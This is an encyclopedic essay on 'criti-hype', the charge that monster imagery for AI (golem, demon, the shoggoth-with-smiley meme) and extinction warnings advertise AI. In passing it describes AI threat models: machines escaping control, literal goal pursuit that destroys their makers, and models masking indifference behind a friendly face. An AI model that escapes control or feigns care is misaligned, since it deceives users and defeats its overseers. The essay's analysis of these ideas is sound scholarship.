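# Criti-hype and the charge that monster imagery flatters AI

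## Golems, demons and shoggoths as pictures of AI

People who write about artificial intelligence often compare it to a dangerous being from legend or fiction, such as a golem, a demon or, since 2022, a shoggoth, a shapeless slave-monster from a horror story by H. P. Lovecraft. Some critics of the technology industry argue that such imagery, together with warnings that AI may end humanity, works as advertising because it makes the product look powerful, whether or not anyone intends it to. They often call it criti-hype, Lee Vinsel's word for criticism that feeds on hype and adds to it. Their opponents answer that no one can determine what the systems can do from a lurid picture or the speaker's interests.

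In September 2026, shortly after several AI researchers and executives said publicly that AI could kill all humans within a decade, the news site Zeteo published two opposing responses on consecutive days. Nate Soares, an AI researcher and author, argued that the threat is real and that people must act on the warning signs at once. In *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, the technology critic Paris Marx (2026) argued that stories of "rogue" AI agents "escaping" bring in press coverage and impress investors, and that the greater threat is environmental and comes from the companies. Much of the wider dispute is also between people who focus on what AI may do and people who focus on how such talk benefits the companies selling it.

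### How a language model becomes an assistant

The shoggoth picture is a comment on how companies train chatbots, and it is hard to understand without knowing how that training works. A large language model is a program containing billions of adjustable numbers. *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*, a scholarly history of the image by Goujon and Ricci, divides the making of ChatGPT into three stages.

The first is pre-training, in which engineers run a huge amount of text, most of it from the internet, through the program, and the program predicts what comes next, one word or piece of a word at a time. When a prediction is poor, the training procedure slightly adjusts the program's numbers to make the real continuation more likely. After enough repetitions, the program can plausibly continue almost any text, such as a recipe, a court ruling or a quarrel on a forum. Nobody writes the rules for this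 by hand, and researchers so far understand only part of how the finished numbers produce the text.

Engineers call the result a base model, which is not yet a chatbot. Given a question, it may well produce another question, as though it were continuing an exam paper. So engineers fine-tune it by training it further on a much smaller set of annotated examples, such as questions with good answers. The next stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People score the chatbot's responses, and the company uses the scores in further training to make the kinds of responses they liked more probable.

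Most researchers agree that RLHF improves a model's behaviour, according to the Genetic Literacy Project's *What is the Shoggoth?*, which reprints the opening of a 2023 *New York Times* article by Kevin Roose. Some still argue that it leaves the underlying model as strange as before. The mask in the drawing reflects the fact that the later stages of training start from the numbers that pre-training produced and use far less data. It is harder to say how deeply those stages change the model.

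### The golem

The golem comes from Jewish legend, and the most famous of its many versions concerns Judah Löw, a rabbi in sixteenth-century Prague. In The Wilson Quarterly's *Ignorance and Bliss*, Löw makes a figure of clay and brings it to life by putting a slip of paper with God's name into its mouth. The golem does his bidding, resting only on the Sabbath. A contributor to the Humanist mailing list adds an ending in *Golems*, in which the rabbi finds he cannot control his servant and puts it to sleep for good in a synagogue attic where nobody may go even now.

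The same contributor remembered Israelis in the 1950s calling the first computers "the golem". The joke was that the machines were brainless, and it was probably a retort to the usual term for them at the time, the Hebrew for "electronic brain". Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, later named one research institute's new computer Golem Aleph, or Golem number one. A monster's name need not flatter a machine, since "golem" was first applied to computers partly as a put-down.

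Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), put the golem in the title of his 1964 book *God & Golem, Inc.* He was most concerned about the danger of literal obedience, which he illustrated with tales of magic. In W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", an old couple wish on a talisman for £200. A man from their son's factory then tells them that their son has died in an accident there, and offers them £200 in sympathy. Wiener wrote that such magic grants "what you ask for, not what you should have asked for". He expected the same of machines that learn, and his argument does not require them to have desires or hate anyone. A machine set to win a war game will pursue victory as the programmer defined it, even if that means exterminating the programmer's own side, unless the definition includes survival.

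By 1977 the golem was part of the AI field's account of its origins, though a smaller part than later retellings suggest. *A Demon in a Box?*, by the media scholar Shira Chess, describes a panel at that year's International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence where the historian Pamela McCorduck and three AI pioneers began the story of AI with the Greek god Hephaestus and with golems. McCorduck's own text does open with Hephaestus, the lame smith who forged golden attendants to help him walk, but it has only one sentence on the golem. She thought the golem story too familiar to repeat, and mentioned it mainly because several scientists in cybernetics and AI came from families that claimed descent from Rabbi Löw.

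McCorduck distinguished two old attitudes to artificial minds. The "Hellenic" attitude is curious and at ease with the idea, while the "Hebraic" one holds that it is fraudulent, wicked and even blasphemous. She admitted that the division was a convenience. The charges of fraud and wickedness conflict, because a fake mind would lack the powers it needed to do harm. Today's critics of AI are divided in much the same way. McCorduck also recalled that publicity for an early chess program by one of IBM's own programmers horrified the company, which feared that intelligent machines would seem so threatening that customers would stop buying computers.

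### The demon

Unlike a golem, which somebody has to make, a demon already exists when the magician summons it. It therefore arrives with its own purposes, and the magician needs some way to bind it. Wiener retells the classic case from the *Thousand and One Nights*. King Solomon had shut a rebellious jinni in a jar and closed it with his seal. The jinni at first intended to reward whoever let him out, but after ages in the jar he resolved to kill that person instead. The fisherman who breaks the seal survives only by playing on the jinni's vanity. He gets the jinni to show how so large a being could fit into so small a jar, then claps the lid back on.

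In 2014 Elon Musk likened building AI to "summoning the demon", and in 2016 the philosopher Nick Bostrom compared it to creating a genie. Chess puts the two remarks side by side, but they warn of different things. A demon is dangerous because of what it wants. Chess notes that the point of Bostrom's genie is to get one's commands right, which is also Wiener's worry about the monkey's paw.

Chess's own symbol for AI is a wine cabinet that Kevin Mannis offered for sale on eBay in 2003, warning that it held a dybbuk, a malicious spirit of Jewish folklore. In 2021 he admitted that he had made the story up, but past and present owners kept insisting that the cabinet was cursed. Chess asks her readers to keep the cabinet in mind when they think about AI, and says she does not know whether AI has a demon in it.

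### The shoggoth and its mask

Lovecraft wrote *At the Mountains of Madness* in 1931, and a magazine published it in 1936. Explorers in Antarctica find a dead city whose carvings record the history of the Old Ones, star-headed beings who came to Earth before it had any life. The Old Ones manufacture shoggoths to do their heavy work. Shoggoths are masses of jelly, about fifteen feet across when round, that grow whatever temporary limbs and organs a task needs. The Old Ones direct them by hypnotic suggestion and use them to raise cities under the sea. In the Project Gutenberg text, the shoggoths eventually acquire "a dangerous degree of accidental intelligence". They begin to shape themselves unprompted, with a "stubborn volition" that echoes their masters' will without always obeying it. The Old Ones finally have to fight a war to subdue them. They win it completely and then break the shoggoths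 in as cowboys broke wild horses.

Short accounts of the story tend to leave out that victory. Goujon and Ricci write that the creation of the shoggoths caused the civilisation's collapse, and an essay on the forum LessWrong, *the llm shoggoth meme is weirder than you think*, also describes the shoggoths as destroying their makers. The shoggoths do outlast their makers, since the explorers flee from one in the tunnels. The essay also suggests that the shoggoths had no capacity for rational self-interest, so their war was closer to a malfunction than to a rebellion. Lovecraft gives them no motive, which supports this reading, but the "stubborn volition" counts against it.

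People first linked shoggoths with AI because of how AI-generated images looked. In June 2015, an image made with a Google technique, full of eyes and melting animals, leaked onto Reddit, and a commenter asked whether the computer had created a shoggoth. Goujon and Ricci gathered 1,271 relevant posts from ten years of Twitter (now X) and found that people mostly used the word for the pictures AI systems produced until December 2022, when it came to mean the systems themselves.

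That change goes back to one drawing. On 30 December 2022, a month after the release of ChatGPT, a Twitter user posted that humans could not accept the truth about GPT-3, OpenAI's language model, and so had modified it to be understandable. Another user, TetraspaceWest, replied with a crude sketch of two identical creatures covered in tentacles and eyes, the first labelled "GPT-3" and the second "GPT-3 + RLHF". The second creature had a small smiley-face mask on one tentacle.

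TetraspaceWest wanted a recognisable shorthand for something inhuman and incomprehensible. In a message to Roose, reproduced in *Meme in AI* (O'Toole, 2024), the artist explained that the shoggoth stands for something that thinks in a way "totally different from the way that humans think". The comparison implied that a model's true nature might be unknowable, not necessarily that the model was evil or sentient.

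The picture spread quickly among people who build AI or write about it. On 5 February 2023 the user anthrupad posted a more elaborate version as a labelled diagram. According to Nathan Lambert's slides in *What's With the Shoggoths?*, the creature represents pre-training, a small human face represents fine-tuning, and the smiley on a stick represents RLHF. Helen Toner, then on OpenAI's board, used this version in March to explain the stages of training, in a thread that drew nearly 700,000 views. Musk had posted a shoggoth in February that received 72,000 likes before he deleted it, according to Know Your Meme's *Shoggoth with Smiley Face*. Roose first saw the creature on a sticker on the laptop of an AI executive, who told him it was "the most important meme in A.I."

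The shoggoth meme has lasted. Lambert, who teaches a course on this kind of training, photographed shoggoth stickers at a conference party in December 2025, and thinks the meme now has less to do with RLHF than with how little anyone understands the models. A commenter from Lightcone, the team that runs LessWrong, reports that its members say "shoggoth" where others would say "Claude", to remind themselves that they are dealing with something alien. In May 2026 a writer for UnHerd (2026) linked the name of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to Lovecraft, because "mythos" in English chiefly recalls the Cthulhu Mythos, the shared world of Lovecraft's stories, but allowed that the company might not have intended the association.

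### Five claims in one picture

To call AI a monster can mean at least five things, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. **Great power.** The system can do a great deal, perhaps more than people can. This is a claim about capability.
2. **A will of its own.** It has goals and acts to reach them. This is a claim about agency.
3. **Malice or indifference.** It wishes people harm, or gives their interests no weight.
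4. **A nature nobody understands.** Even its makers cannot explain how it works.
5. **Escape from control.** Its makers cannot reliably stop or correct it.

The beings differ a good deal in which of these they bring along.

| | Golem | Demon | Shoggoth in Lovecraft | Shoggoth with mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great power | Lent by its maker | Yes | Yes, it raises cities | On some readings |
| A will of its own | No | Yes, from the start | Yes, by accident | Not necessarily |
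| Malice or indifference | No malice, but a literal servant ignores whatever the order left out | Malice | No motive given | Not necessarily |
| A nature nobody understands | No, the rabbi knows what animates it | In part, though the magician knows how to bind it | In part, since its intelligence was never planned | Yes, this is the point |
| Escape from control | Yes, in the Prague ending | Yes, if the binding fails | Yes, until the Old Ones win the war | At most a hint: the mask could slip |

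The last column is the least settled, because people keep adding claims to the drawing. TetraspaceWest claimed only the fourth item. O'Toole reads the creatures as indifferent to human needs and the mask as a way for them to pretend to care, which includes the third. Know Your Meme defines the image as being about AI tools' "true powers", which is the first. A commenter on that page insists that the meme is entirely unironic and that humanity is not on track to survive, which adds the fifth. Someone who puts the sticker on a laptop may mean any of these, so anyone who objects to it may be denying a claim that the owner never made.

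Evidence that a machine has one of these traits is not evidence that it has the others. Wiener's war machine is powerful and out of control, but it has no will beyond the rules somebody gave it. Showing that a language model has no desires would rule out the comparison to a demon but not the comparison to a golem.

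## Vinsel's argument about criticism that feeds on hype

Lee Vinsel teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech. In *You're Doing It Wrong*, a February 2021 essay on Medium, Vinsel (2021) welcomed the growing amount of writing about technology's problems as mostly a good thing. He objected to one part of it, which he said is "parasitic upon and even inflates hype".

Vinsel defines criti-hype as "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype", in a passage that Doug Belshaw quotes in his blog post *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug*. According to Belshaw, Vinsel also considered "hype-o-crit", which he thought meaner but often more accurate.

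### From press release to hellscape

The argument starts with boosters, the entrepreneurs and publicity offices who say that a technology will soon transform society. Vinsel names Elon Musk as one, and lists AI, self-driving cars, genetic engineering and cryptocurrencies among the technologies. Boosters stress the benefits, and some critics keep their picture of enormous change but replace the benefits with dangers, as if they had taken start-ups' press releases and covered them "with hellscapes".

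Suppose a company announces that its software will soon do the work of most lawyers, and a critic replies that most lawyers will soon be out of a job. They disagree about whether this is good, but both assume the software will be able to do the work, and neither has shown that it will.

The critic's reply may also help the company. People discount a sales claim from someone with a financial stake in the product, but they are less likely to discount it when the company's opponents repeat it. The novelist and technology activist Cory Doctorow made this point about jobs on his blog, Pluralistic (2024). A boss who has heard from a vendor that AI can replace the staff, and then hears AI's critics panicking about mass unemployment, may believe the vendor.

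Critics benefit from hype too. In the passage Belshaw quotes, Vinsel writes that since at least the 1990s university researchers have won significant grants to study the social and moral side of one "emerging technology" after another. He says many of them, though certainly not all, repeated and even enlarged the industry's most dramatic promises, and he calls the worst offenders "the professional concern trolls of technoculture". Belshaw adds that algorithms reward whatever seems amazing or terrible. He says measured work, like the report he co-wrote for Friends of the Earth listing good points and bad ones, does not produce outlandish headlines.

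Finally, this kind of criticism harms everyone else, because effort spent on imagined problems can't go to present ones. Vinsel took this part of the argument largely from earlier writers.

These steps need different kinds of evidence. A reader can compare a critic's article with a company's publicity to find out whether the critic has borrowed the company's picture of the future. Finding out whether the borrowing makes anyone believe the company requires evidence about audiences, which comparing the texts can't provide.

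### The mind-control ray

The most developed example concerns social media, and Doctorow was making the argument before Vinsel coined "criti-hype". In August 2020 Boing Boing (2020) published his summary of a short book replying to Shoshana Zuboff, who coined the phrase "surveillance capitalism". Doctorow shared her alarm but disagreed about the cause. He thought the big technology companies were dangerous because they were monopolies, and that they had no AI-enhanced power to brainwash people.

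Doctorow later adopted Vinsel's word and used it against Barack Obama, who had blamed "the algorithm" for the spread of conspiracy theories in a speech at Stanford in April 2022. Pluralistic's *Don't believe Obama's Big Tech criti-hype* explains how such a speech could help Google and Facebook. Both charge advertisers a premium by promising that machine learning can bypass people's judgement and steer their behaviour. If Facebook's system can make someone's uncle believe in QAnon, it should be very good at selling him things. Doctorow imagines Google telling its customers, "even Obama says so!" He also finds it odd that people who think these companies lie about every other part of the advertising business believe their claims about machine learning.

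He then gives reasons to think the power is small. Procter & Gamble stopped spending $100 million a year on online advertising and saw no drop in sales. Facebook once enrolled 61 million users, without their consent, in an experiment to see whether it could get them to vote in a US election, and about 280,000 people voted who otherwise would not have. Doctorow puts the effect at 0.39%, or about four extra voters in an average precinct of 1,100 people. (His own totals give nearer 0.46%, or five voters, which makes no difference to the argument.)

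The evidence is uneven. One company's sales can hold steady for many reasons. Doctorow also says that margins of 0.39% do not decide American elections, but 537 votes in Florida decided the presidency in 2000. Still, an effect of this size on turnout is very far from mind control.

Doctorow argues instead that surveillance helps advertisers *find* people. Companies can advertise cheerleading uniforms to cheerleaders, or quack remedies to people who already belong to conspiracy groups. Those people are receptive because regulators really have failed them, as in the opioid epidemic, and he blames much of that failure on monopoly. If the public thinks of technology executives as "evil sorcerers who must be tamed", it will try to tame them and leave their market power alone. This is the same complaint made about demon imagery, though here the company is the magician.

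It matters a good deal that Doctorow brought figures.

Repeating a company's claim adds to hype only if the claim is exaggerated, and calling the criticism criti-hype does not show that the claim is. A critic who repeats a true claim is right, even if the company is pleased. The claim that companies benefit from such criticism is less well supported, since Doctorow made up the sales pitch that quotes Obama rather than citing a real one.

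### Wishful worries

The idea of the wishful worry comes from a 2019 essay by the historian of technology David Brock. He defines wishful worries as "problems that it would be nice to have", a phrase quoted in the science writer John Horgan's Scientific American column *Premature Freak-Outs about Techno-Enhancement*. Examples include how people will fight boredom if biotechnology lets them live far longer, and how anyone will keep a secret once technology makes telepathy possible. Brock contrasts these with "actual agonies", such as ecological collapse, the growth of inequality and the rise of fascist movements.

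Horgan had noticed the same habit for years. In one of his examples, the psychiatrist Peter Kramer worried in 1993 that Prozac might make people "better than well", and so perhaps less than fully human. Horgan suspects that many readers ignored the philosophical worry and simply wanted the drug. He says Prozac worked no better than older antidepressants, which were scarcely better than placebos. In another example, a White House council on bioethics asked in 2003 whether someone who had downloaded a physics textbook into a brain chip would really *know* physics, though nobody could do this or had much idea how to begin.

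Horgan asks only that ethicists start from a realistic view of current research. He does not want them to wait until every technical question is settled, because by then it may be too late to restrain the technology.

Brock's phrase fits some worries about AI better than others. Boredom in a very long life would be a nice problem to have, because the person gets to live that long. Human extinction has no such benefit. A critic can still say that people who fear extinction take an extraordinary technology for granted, but this is a complaint about evidence, and Brock's phrase adds little to it.

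The historian Luke Fernandez nevertheless applied the idea of wishful worrying to AI doom in May 2023. Salon's *From "holy hype" to AI sentience* (2023) argues that people who indulge in such worrying would rather imagine a future injustice than deal with the harms AI does now. Fernandez is also concerned about what talk of autonomous machines hides, and compares it to the Turk, a chess-playing automaton built in 1770 and brought to America in 1826, which seemed to think for itself but had a chess expert hidden inside. When people describe AI as having goals of its own, he writes, they lose sight of the goals of OpenAI and Microsoft, and of the writers whose work was used to train it.

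Fernandez, himself a critic of AI hype, then says that such criticism is "itself overhyped". Stories about technology out of control can be useful without being literally true. In Mary Shelley's novel, Victor Frankenstein can see his creature only as a wonder or a horror, and he loses control of it because he abandons it. On this reading, the story is about the need to look after what one has made, which is a reason to judge monster stories individually.

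### Nordmann's "if and then"

Fourteen years before Vinsel's essay, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann made a similar complaint about the ethics of nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules. Ethicists were then debating immortality, mind-reading machines and radically enhanced human beings, which nanotechnology might one day make possible. In *If and Then*, Nordmann (2007) criticised supporters and opponents alike, because both lent credibility to these prospects. He thought a debate could be "future friendly" even when its participants rejected the future with moral outrage.

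Vinsel traced the problem to a type of sentence. One of his examples, which he credited to the futurologist Ian Pearson and others, says roughly that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, we need to change criminal law so that it can hold machines responsible.

A careful version would be: "If machines ever came to act on goals of their own, lawmakers would have to decide whether a machine can commit a crime." Even someone who thinks such machines are impossible can agree with this, because accepting it doesn't commit anyone to act yet.

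In Pearson's version, *we need* to change the law, apparently now. But that duty follows only if machines are becoming agents in the relevant sense, and nobody has shown that they are. Pearson's version drops this condition without argument. It also leaves out several questions, such as whether the trend is real, how long it would take and whether people might choose not to build the machines at all.

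The slide can also reinforce itself. Nordmann describes an anthology on human enhancement that presents the visionaries first and then critical responses to them. The only support for the claim that the technology is coming is that some people are making a case for it. He quotes a *Guardian* article that defends a forecast of routine brain implants within thirty years by calling it the most conservative of several scenarios. No cognitive scientists or medical researchers were consulted for the article. Nordmann also makes a version of the advertising charge. Ethicists liked to ask what patients should do when nanomedicine detects diseases that nobody can treat. He thought the question was popular because it flatters the researchers by assuming that their diagnostic tools will work.

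Nordmann made three objections to speculative ethics. He argued that it rests on credulity, that it wastes ethical concern, which he considered scarce, and that it asks people to judge a future in which their present values will supposedly no longer apply, leaving them no basis for judgment. The last objection has some force against debates about superhuman descendants. It has much less against warnings that AI may kill everyone, because people can condemn that outcome by their present values.

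He thought there was a proper way to worry about the future, and his example was global warming. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, without assuming any scientific breakthroughs, and only then looked for ways to slow it. Two years later, in *Mind the gap revisited*, Nordmann and Rip (2009) again called for ethical attention to nanotechnology, provided it did not turn into "speculative ethics".

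The usual answer is that a terrible enough outcome deserves preparation even when it is unlikely. Nordmann would presumably reply that one still needs some grounds for thinking it possible in practice, and he accused Nick Bostrom of doing without them. Bostrom had written that anyone who pictures 2050 without human-level AI is making "a big assumption that could well turn out to be false", and so should consider the alternative. Nordmann compared this to the way creationists exploit the lack of absolute proof for evolution. This example has aged worst of all the ones he gave, because Bostrom was asking people to consider a possibility, and the progress of AI since 2007 has made that look like good advice. The bad example doesn't refute the rule that one should establish the "if" first, but following the rule means checking the "if" again whenever the evidence changes.

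Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) have since applied these ideas to AI by reviewing 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk, meaning the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. They cite both Nordmann's slide and Brock's wishful worries, and ask whether the futures in these papers are plausible enough to deserve regulators' attention. They found many bold claims with little support, and some authors who defined dangerous AI by its consciousness or self-awareness, which nobody knows how to observe from outside. This criticism of the papers is fair, but the search dates from September 2024 and covered only two academic databases, while much of the debate takes place in books and blogs. Weak arguments in journals are also little evidence of what the machines can do.

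### Vinsel on chatbots and on choosing a subject

In 2023 Vinsel applied his argument to generative AI in an article for managers, *Don't Get Distracted by the Hype Around Generative AI*, in MIT Sloan Management Review. It starts from the idea that stories about the future drive technology bubbles, and that the early stories are almost always wrong. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had said that AI would eclipse the agricultural and industrial revolutions and the internet combined. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, had called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful systems because it said they threatened humanity. Vinsel thought both were promoting "feverish visions of the future", disconnected from what a business could reliably do with the tools it had.

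Vinsel was equally doubtful about forecasts of mass unemployment. A widely reported study by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had estimated how many jobs language models would affect. Following two other writers, Vinsel pointed out that it used the same government database as a 2016 study whose predictions did not seem to be coming true. He told managers to ask "What do we know?" and "What is the evidence?" before questions like "What are the implications?"

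This is sensible advice for someone deciding what software to buy, but it does not settle whether AI will be dangerous in twenty years. Vinsel himself quotes Amara's law, which holds that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and *underestimate* them in the long run. A manager planning next year's budget can concentrate on the first half of the law, but anyone assessing the long-term danger has to consider both.

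Vinsel again addressed academics in his April 2024 essay. Neil Selwyn, who studies technology in education, summarises it in the National Education Policy Center's *Start Where the Pain Is*. Vinsel complains that scholars who say they care about suffering keep choosing to study technologies that hardly exist. He wants them to start with the pain, such as unsafe housing, dirty water or stress, and only then ask what part technology plays in it. His model is Julia Ticona's research on insecure workers. She found people to interview in phone shops and petrol stations and learned how their phones fitted into their working lives. She had expected that no particular app would be to blame, and the harms she found came largely from being connected to a system that profits from inequality.

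Selwyn sees the same fault in his own field, educational technology, where critics have attacked classroom headbands that measure brain activity, although hardly any schools use them. One defence is that early criticism may stop a bad product from spreading, but Selwyn doubts that critics can take the credit. He thinks many of these companies mainly want an idea that will attract investment, and that a scathing article helps to keep the idea in circulation.

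Vinsel's rule works well for a headband that schools do not buy, but chatbots are a harder case. By 2024 so many people used chatbots that a scholar who started with the troubles of students or office workers would soon have come across them anyway. The rule would have led that scholar to study what chatbots were already doing, but it would have been little help in working out what later systems might do.

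### How the word moved from outsiders to insiders

Vinsel aimed the term "criti-hype" mainly at academics, journalists and other outsiders who believed too much of what companies told them. In February 2023 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, recommended Vinsel's essay on Twitter and described criti-hype as work that "magnifies the imagined dangers of a new technology". He kept Vinsel's point about feeding on hype but added that the dangers are imaginary. Vinsel had used the term to complain that critics were doing the industry's advertising for it, but a senior scientist in the industry could now use it to dismiss the industry's critics.

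Others made the charge against the people selling the technology, an idea that predates the word "criti-hype". In the column on wishful worries, Horgan had already said he suspected Musk of ranting about super-intelligent machines to market his own investments in AI. Vice introduced a podcast episode with Vinsel by remarking that these technologies could ruin us all, or so people tell you "when they're selling something". Bareis and colleagues write that alarmist claims about AI's abilities have brought Musk, Altman, Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen attention, political power and venture capital. Andreessen's inclusion is odd, since he has publicly ridiculed the fear that AI will kill people. By 2026 writers were using "criti-hype" for warnings that AI companies and their employees give about their own products, and Marx's complaint about tales of "rogue" agents has the same target.

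Vinsel's argument only partly applies to researchers who test AI models themselves. The critics he describes *feed on* hype because they take their picture of the future from a company's publicity. A researcher who has spent a month testing an unreleased model does not need the publicity and may know things that contradict it. If that researcher exaggerates, the result is ordinary hype with a frightening subject, which meets only the part of Vinsel's definition about feeding hype.

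The grounds for suspicion also change. The concern with outsiders was ignorance, which a reader can often check by tracing where a claim came from. Someone who works at an AI company may instead have a financial interest, because they may own shares that could rise if investors decide its models are formidable. But the same job gives them access to the models, so their employment is a reason both to listen and to doubt, and it does not show which reason is stronger. It helps if the company publishes something outsiders can test, which is what Vinsel told managers to ask for in 2023.

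An outside critic's alarm was credible, and so could help a company, because the critic seemed to have no stake in its success. A company that warns about its own product does have a stake, so people will believe the warning mainly if it sounds like a reluctant admission. The insider version of the charge therefore depends on whether such warnings harm the company, a question Vinsel had no need to ask about professors. The answer may also differ among insiders, since an employee who resigns and gives up shares to speak is in a very different position from the company's press office.

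## The case that monster imagery advertises AI

Most companies do not want customers to worry that their product will kill them. *Dear AI Companies*, a June 2026 blog post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, imagines Ford publishing a slick report warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames. The report includes an animated graphic of trucks catching fire one after another, and Ford says it can do nothing about the problem as long as less cautious carmakers exist. Newport thinks some AI companies publish reports like this, a practice he calls "doom trolling". Nobody would buy a truck because of the Ford report, so anyone who says that frightening talk sells AI has to explain why AI is different from trucks.

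### From monster to market value

The explanation has four steps, though few writers set out all of them:

1. Anyone who compares AI to a demon or a shoggoth takes for granted that it is powerful.
2. The audience concludes that it can do a great deal, including useful work.
3. Customers, investors and recruits therefore value the product more highly.
4. The company that made the creature looks like the only one fit to hold it, so people give it money and trust instead of shutting it down.

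Whether monster imagery makes AI sound powerful depends on the monster. A demon implies power, but the Israelis who called the first computers "the golem" meant that they were brainless. In *Selling You The End Of The World*, Karl Bode suggests a rough test of how much the imagery adds, which is to replace "AI" in a headline with "software automation" and see whether the headline has the same effect. "Software automation may escape human control" sounds like a fault in a badly designed product, which is what Bode thinks it would be. The test is a good way for readers to notice an image they have accepted without argument. It can't show that the original headline was false, because a program that breaks into other people's computers does the same damage whatever it is called.

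The argument depends mostly on its second step, the inference from danger to usefulness. The media scholar Michael Serazio (2026) makes this inference as a joke in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, writing that if AI can wipe out civilisation, "it can surely handle some work emails on your behalf". As a general rule the inference is wrong, since a truck that catches fire is no better at carrying loads. It works only when the danger comes from the same ability that does the useful work. A program that is good at finding holes in computer security is valuable to a burglar and to a bank for the same reason, so a bank can learn from a warning about burglars that the program might be useful to it too. A warning that AI could end civilisation is much vaguer, and it gives little evidence about whether AI can be trusted with anyone's email.

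Doctorow's point about Obama and Facebook passes this test, because persuasion is both the danger and the thing Facebook sells. In Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes about press coverage of technology, quotes a similar argument by the journalist Joseph Bernstein and extends it to AI. She thinks a machine on its way to superintelligence would be just as attractive to OpenAI's potential employees and investors.

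At least one company has used the fear of AI in an advertisement. In *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying*, published by Religion News Service, Russell Johnson, a scholar of religion, describes a Super Bowl commercial for Amazon's assistant Alexa+. The actor Chris Hemsworth worries that Alexa+ will murder him, and viewers watch it do so in several ways. Johnson concludes that the producers expect people to be more eager to buy the product after seeing it kill Hemsworth four times. But the commercial is a comedy, and Amazon may equally have meant to dispel the fear by making it look silly.

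Writers mostly assert the third step. Serazio says that the most valuable companies in history need to be selling the most powerful technologies in history, and notes that investors have put hundreds of billions of dollars into AI since the Future of Life Institute called for its six-month halt in March 2023. But they might have invested because the products improved. Chess collects similar remarks, including one by the writer Devansh, who describes artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly everything) as "a shiny new trinket to wave for investors". Devansh is complaining about overpromising, which boosters can do without monster imagery. A critic who singles out monsters needs to explain why fear sells AI better than an ordinary boast, and the best candidate is still that expressing fear sounds like a reluctant admission.

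The fourth step has better support, because the companies have made the argument themselves. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), asks why anyone would keep building something they think has a 10 percent chance of causing human extinction. He answers that the risk is the justification, because if conscientious people don't build it, worse people will. He traces this to 2015, when fear of AI was part of the case for founding OpenAI as a competitor to DeepMind, which Google had recently bought. Anthropic made a version of the argument in June 2026 in *When AI Builds Itself*, the report that provoked Newport's complaint. Bode quotes its warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it "simply lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically". A reader who accepts this will want the careful company to stay ahead, which takes a lot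 of money. But the argument may persuade hardly anyone except the people who make it.

### The "Gollem" and the scares of 2023

Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a non-profit known for attacking social media, gave a talk called "The AI Dilemma" in March 2023. They named the new systems "Gollems", after the golem and the initials of "generative large language multi-modal models". They said the models had acquired abilities that nobody had programmed and that their makers had been slow to notice. They claimed, for example, that models had silently taught themselves research-grade chemistry and had developed theory of mind, the ability to work out what someone else believes, at the level of a nine-year-old child.

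Both examples were weaker than they sounded. Nobody programmed the models with chemistry, but their training text included a good deal of it, and "taught themselves" misleadingly suggests that they chose to study it. The claim about theory of mind came from the psychologist Michal Kosinski, who had given a version of GPT-3 short stories about people with false beliefs. Another psychologist, Tomer Ullman, then changed small details in such stories. In one, a woman looks at a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". When Ullman made the bag transparent, so that she could see the popcorn, the model still predicted that she would believe the label. Later models have done much better with stories like this, so Harris and Raskin's main mistake was treating a disputed result as settled.

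Harris and Raskin had also reversed the old Israeli joke by giving the golem's name to machines that they said were developing a mind.

Soon afterwards the two men and the historian Yuval Noah Harari wrote in a *New York Times* essay, "We have summoned an alien intelligence," and warned that AI's "godlike powers" would master us. According to Weiss-Blatt, Vinsel responded that Harris and Harari were "two of the worst thinkers on new technologies" and that both wrote without empirical research. Vinsel had already objected to Harris's claim, in the film *The Social Dilemma*, that the decisions of social media designers would give two billion people thoughts they had not intended to have. Harris had offered no evidence that designers could do this. In both cases Harris took an industry's highest estimate of its own powers and made it sound sinister, so he is a good example of the kind of critic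 Vinsel had in mind in 2021.

Harris is harder to cast as a salesman for AI, since he was not selling a language model and wanted companies to slow down. Weiss-Blatt answers that people like him and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky make money by selling the panic itself. This is a different accusation, because someone who makes a living from lectures on danger may profit from exaggeration even if every AI company would prefer him to stop.

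She says that Sam Altman, by contrast, was advertising something real. Altman had told interviewers that the bad case for AI was "lights out for all of us" and that people should be happy OpenAI was a little scared. Weiss-Blatt calls this part of the company's marketing strategy. She quotes Brian Merchant of the *Los Angeles Times*, who wrote that a company need not worry about scaring off customers when it is selling "the fearsome power that your service promises". Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, dismissed extinction talk that year as a ghost story.

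The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna were more concerned that such talk distracts from real harms. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, they listed wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care, and accused AI companies of drawing regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios instead. They also called chatbots "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason. If that were right, nearly any monster would exaggerate what chatbots can do. That claim has aged badly, since language models now make discoveries in mathematics, but the harms they listed are no less serious because the software has improved.

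### Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, most recently working on pre-training. He wrote that the two companies "are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", and that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

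Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon's argument was narrower than most summaries of it. Coxon said that the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure they were under, not that it was fake. In his account, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they thought a competitor would go faster if they stopped. He also thought that private companies should not make this decision alone.

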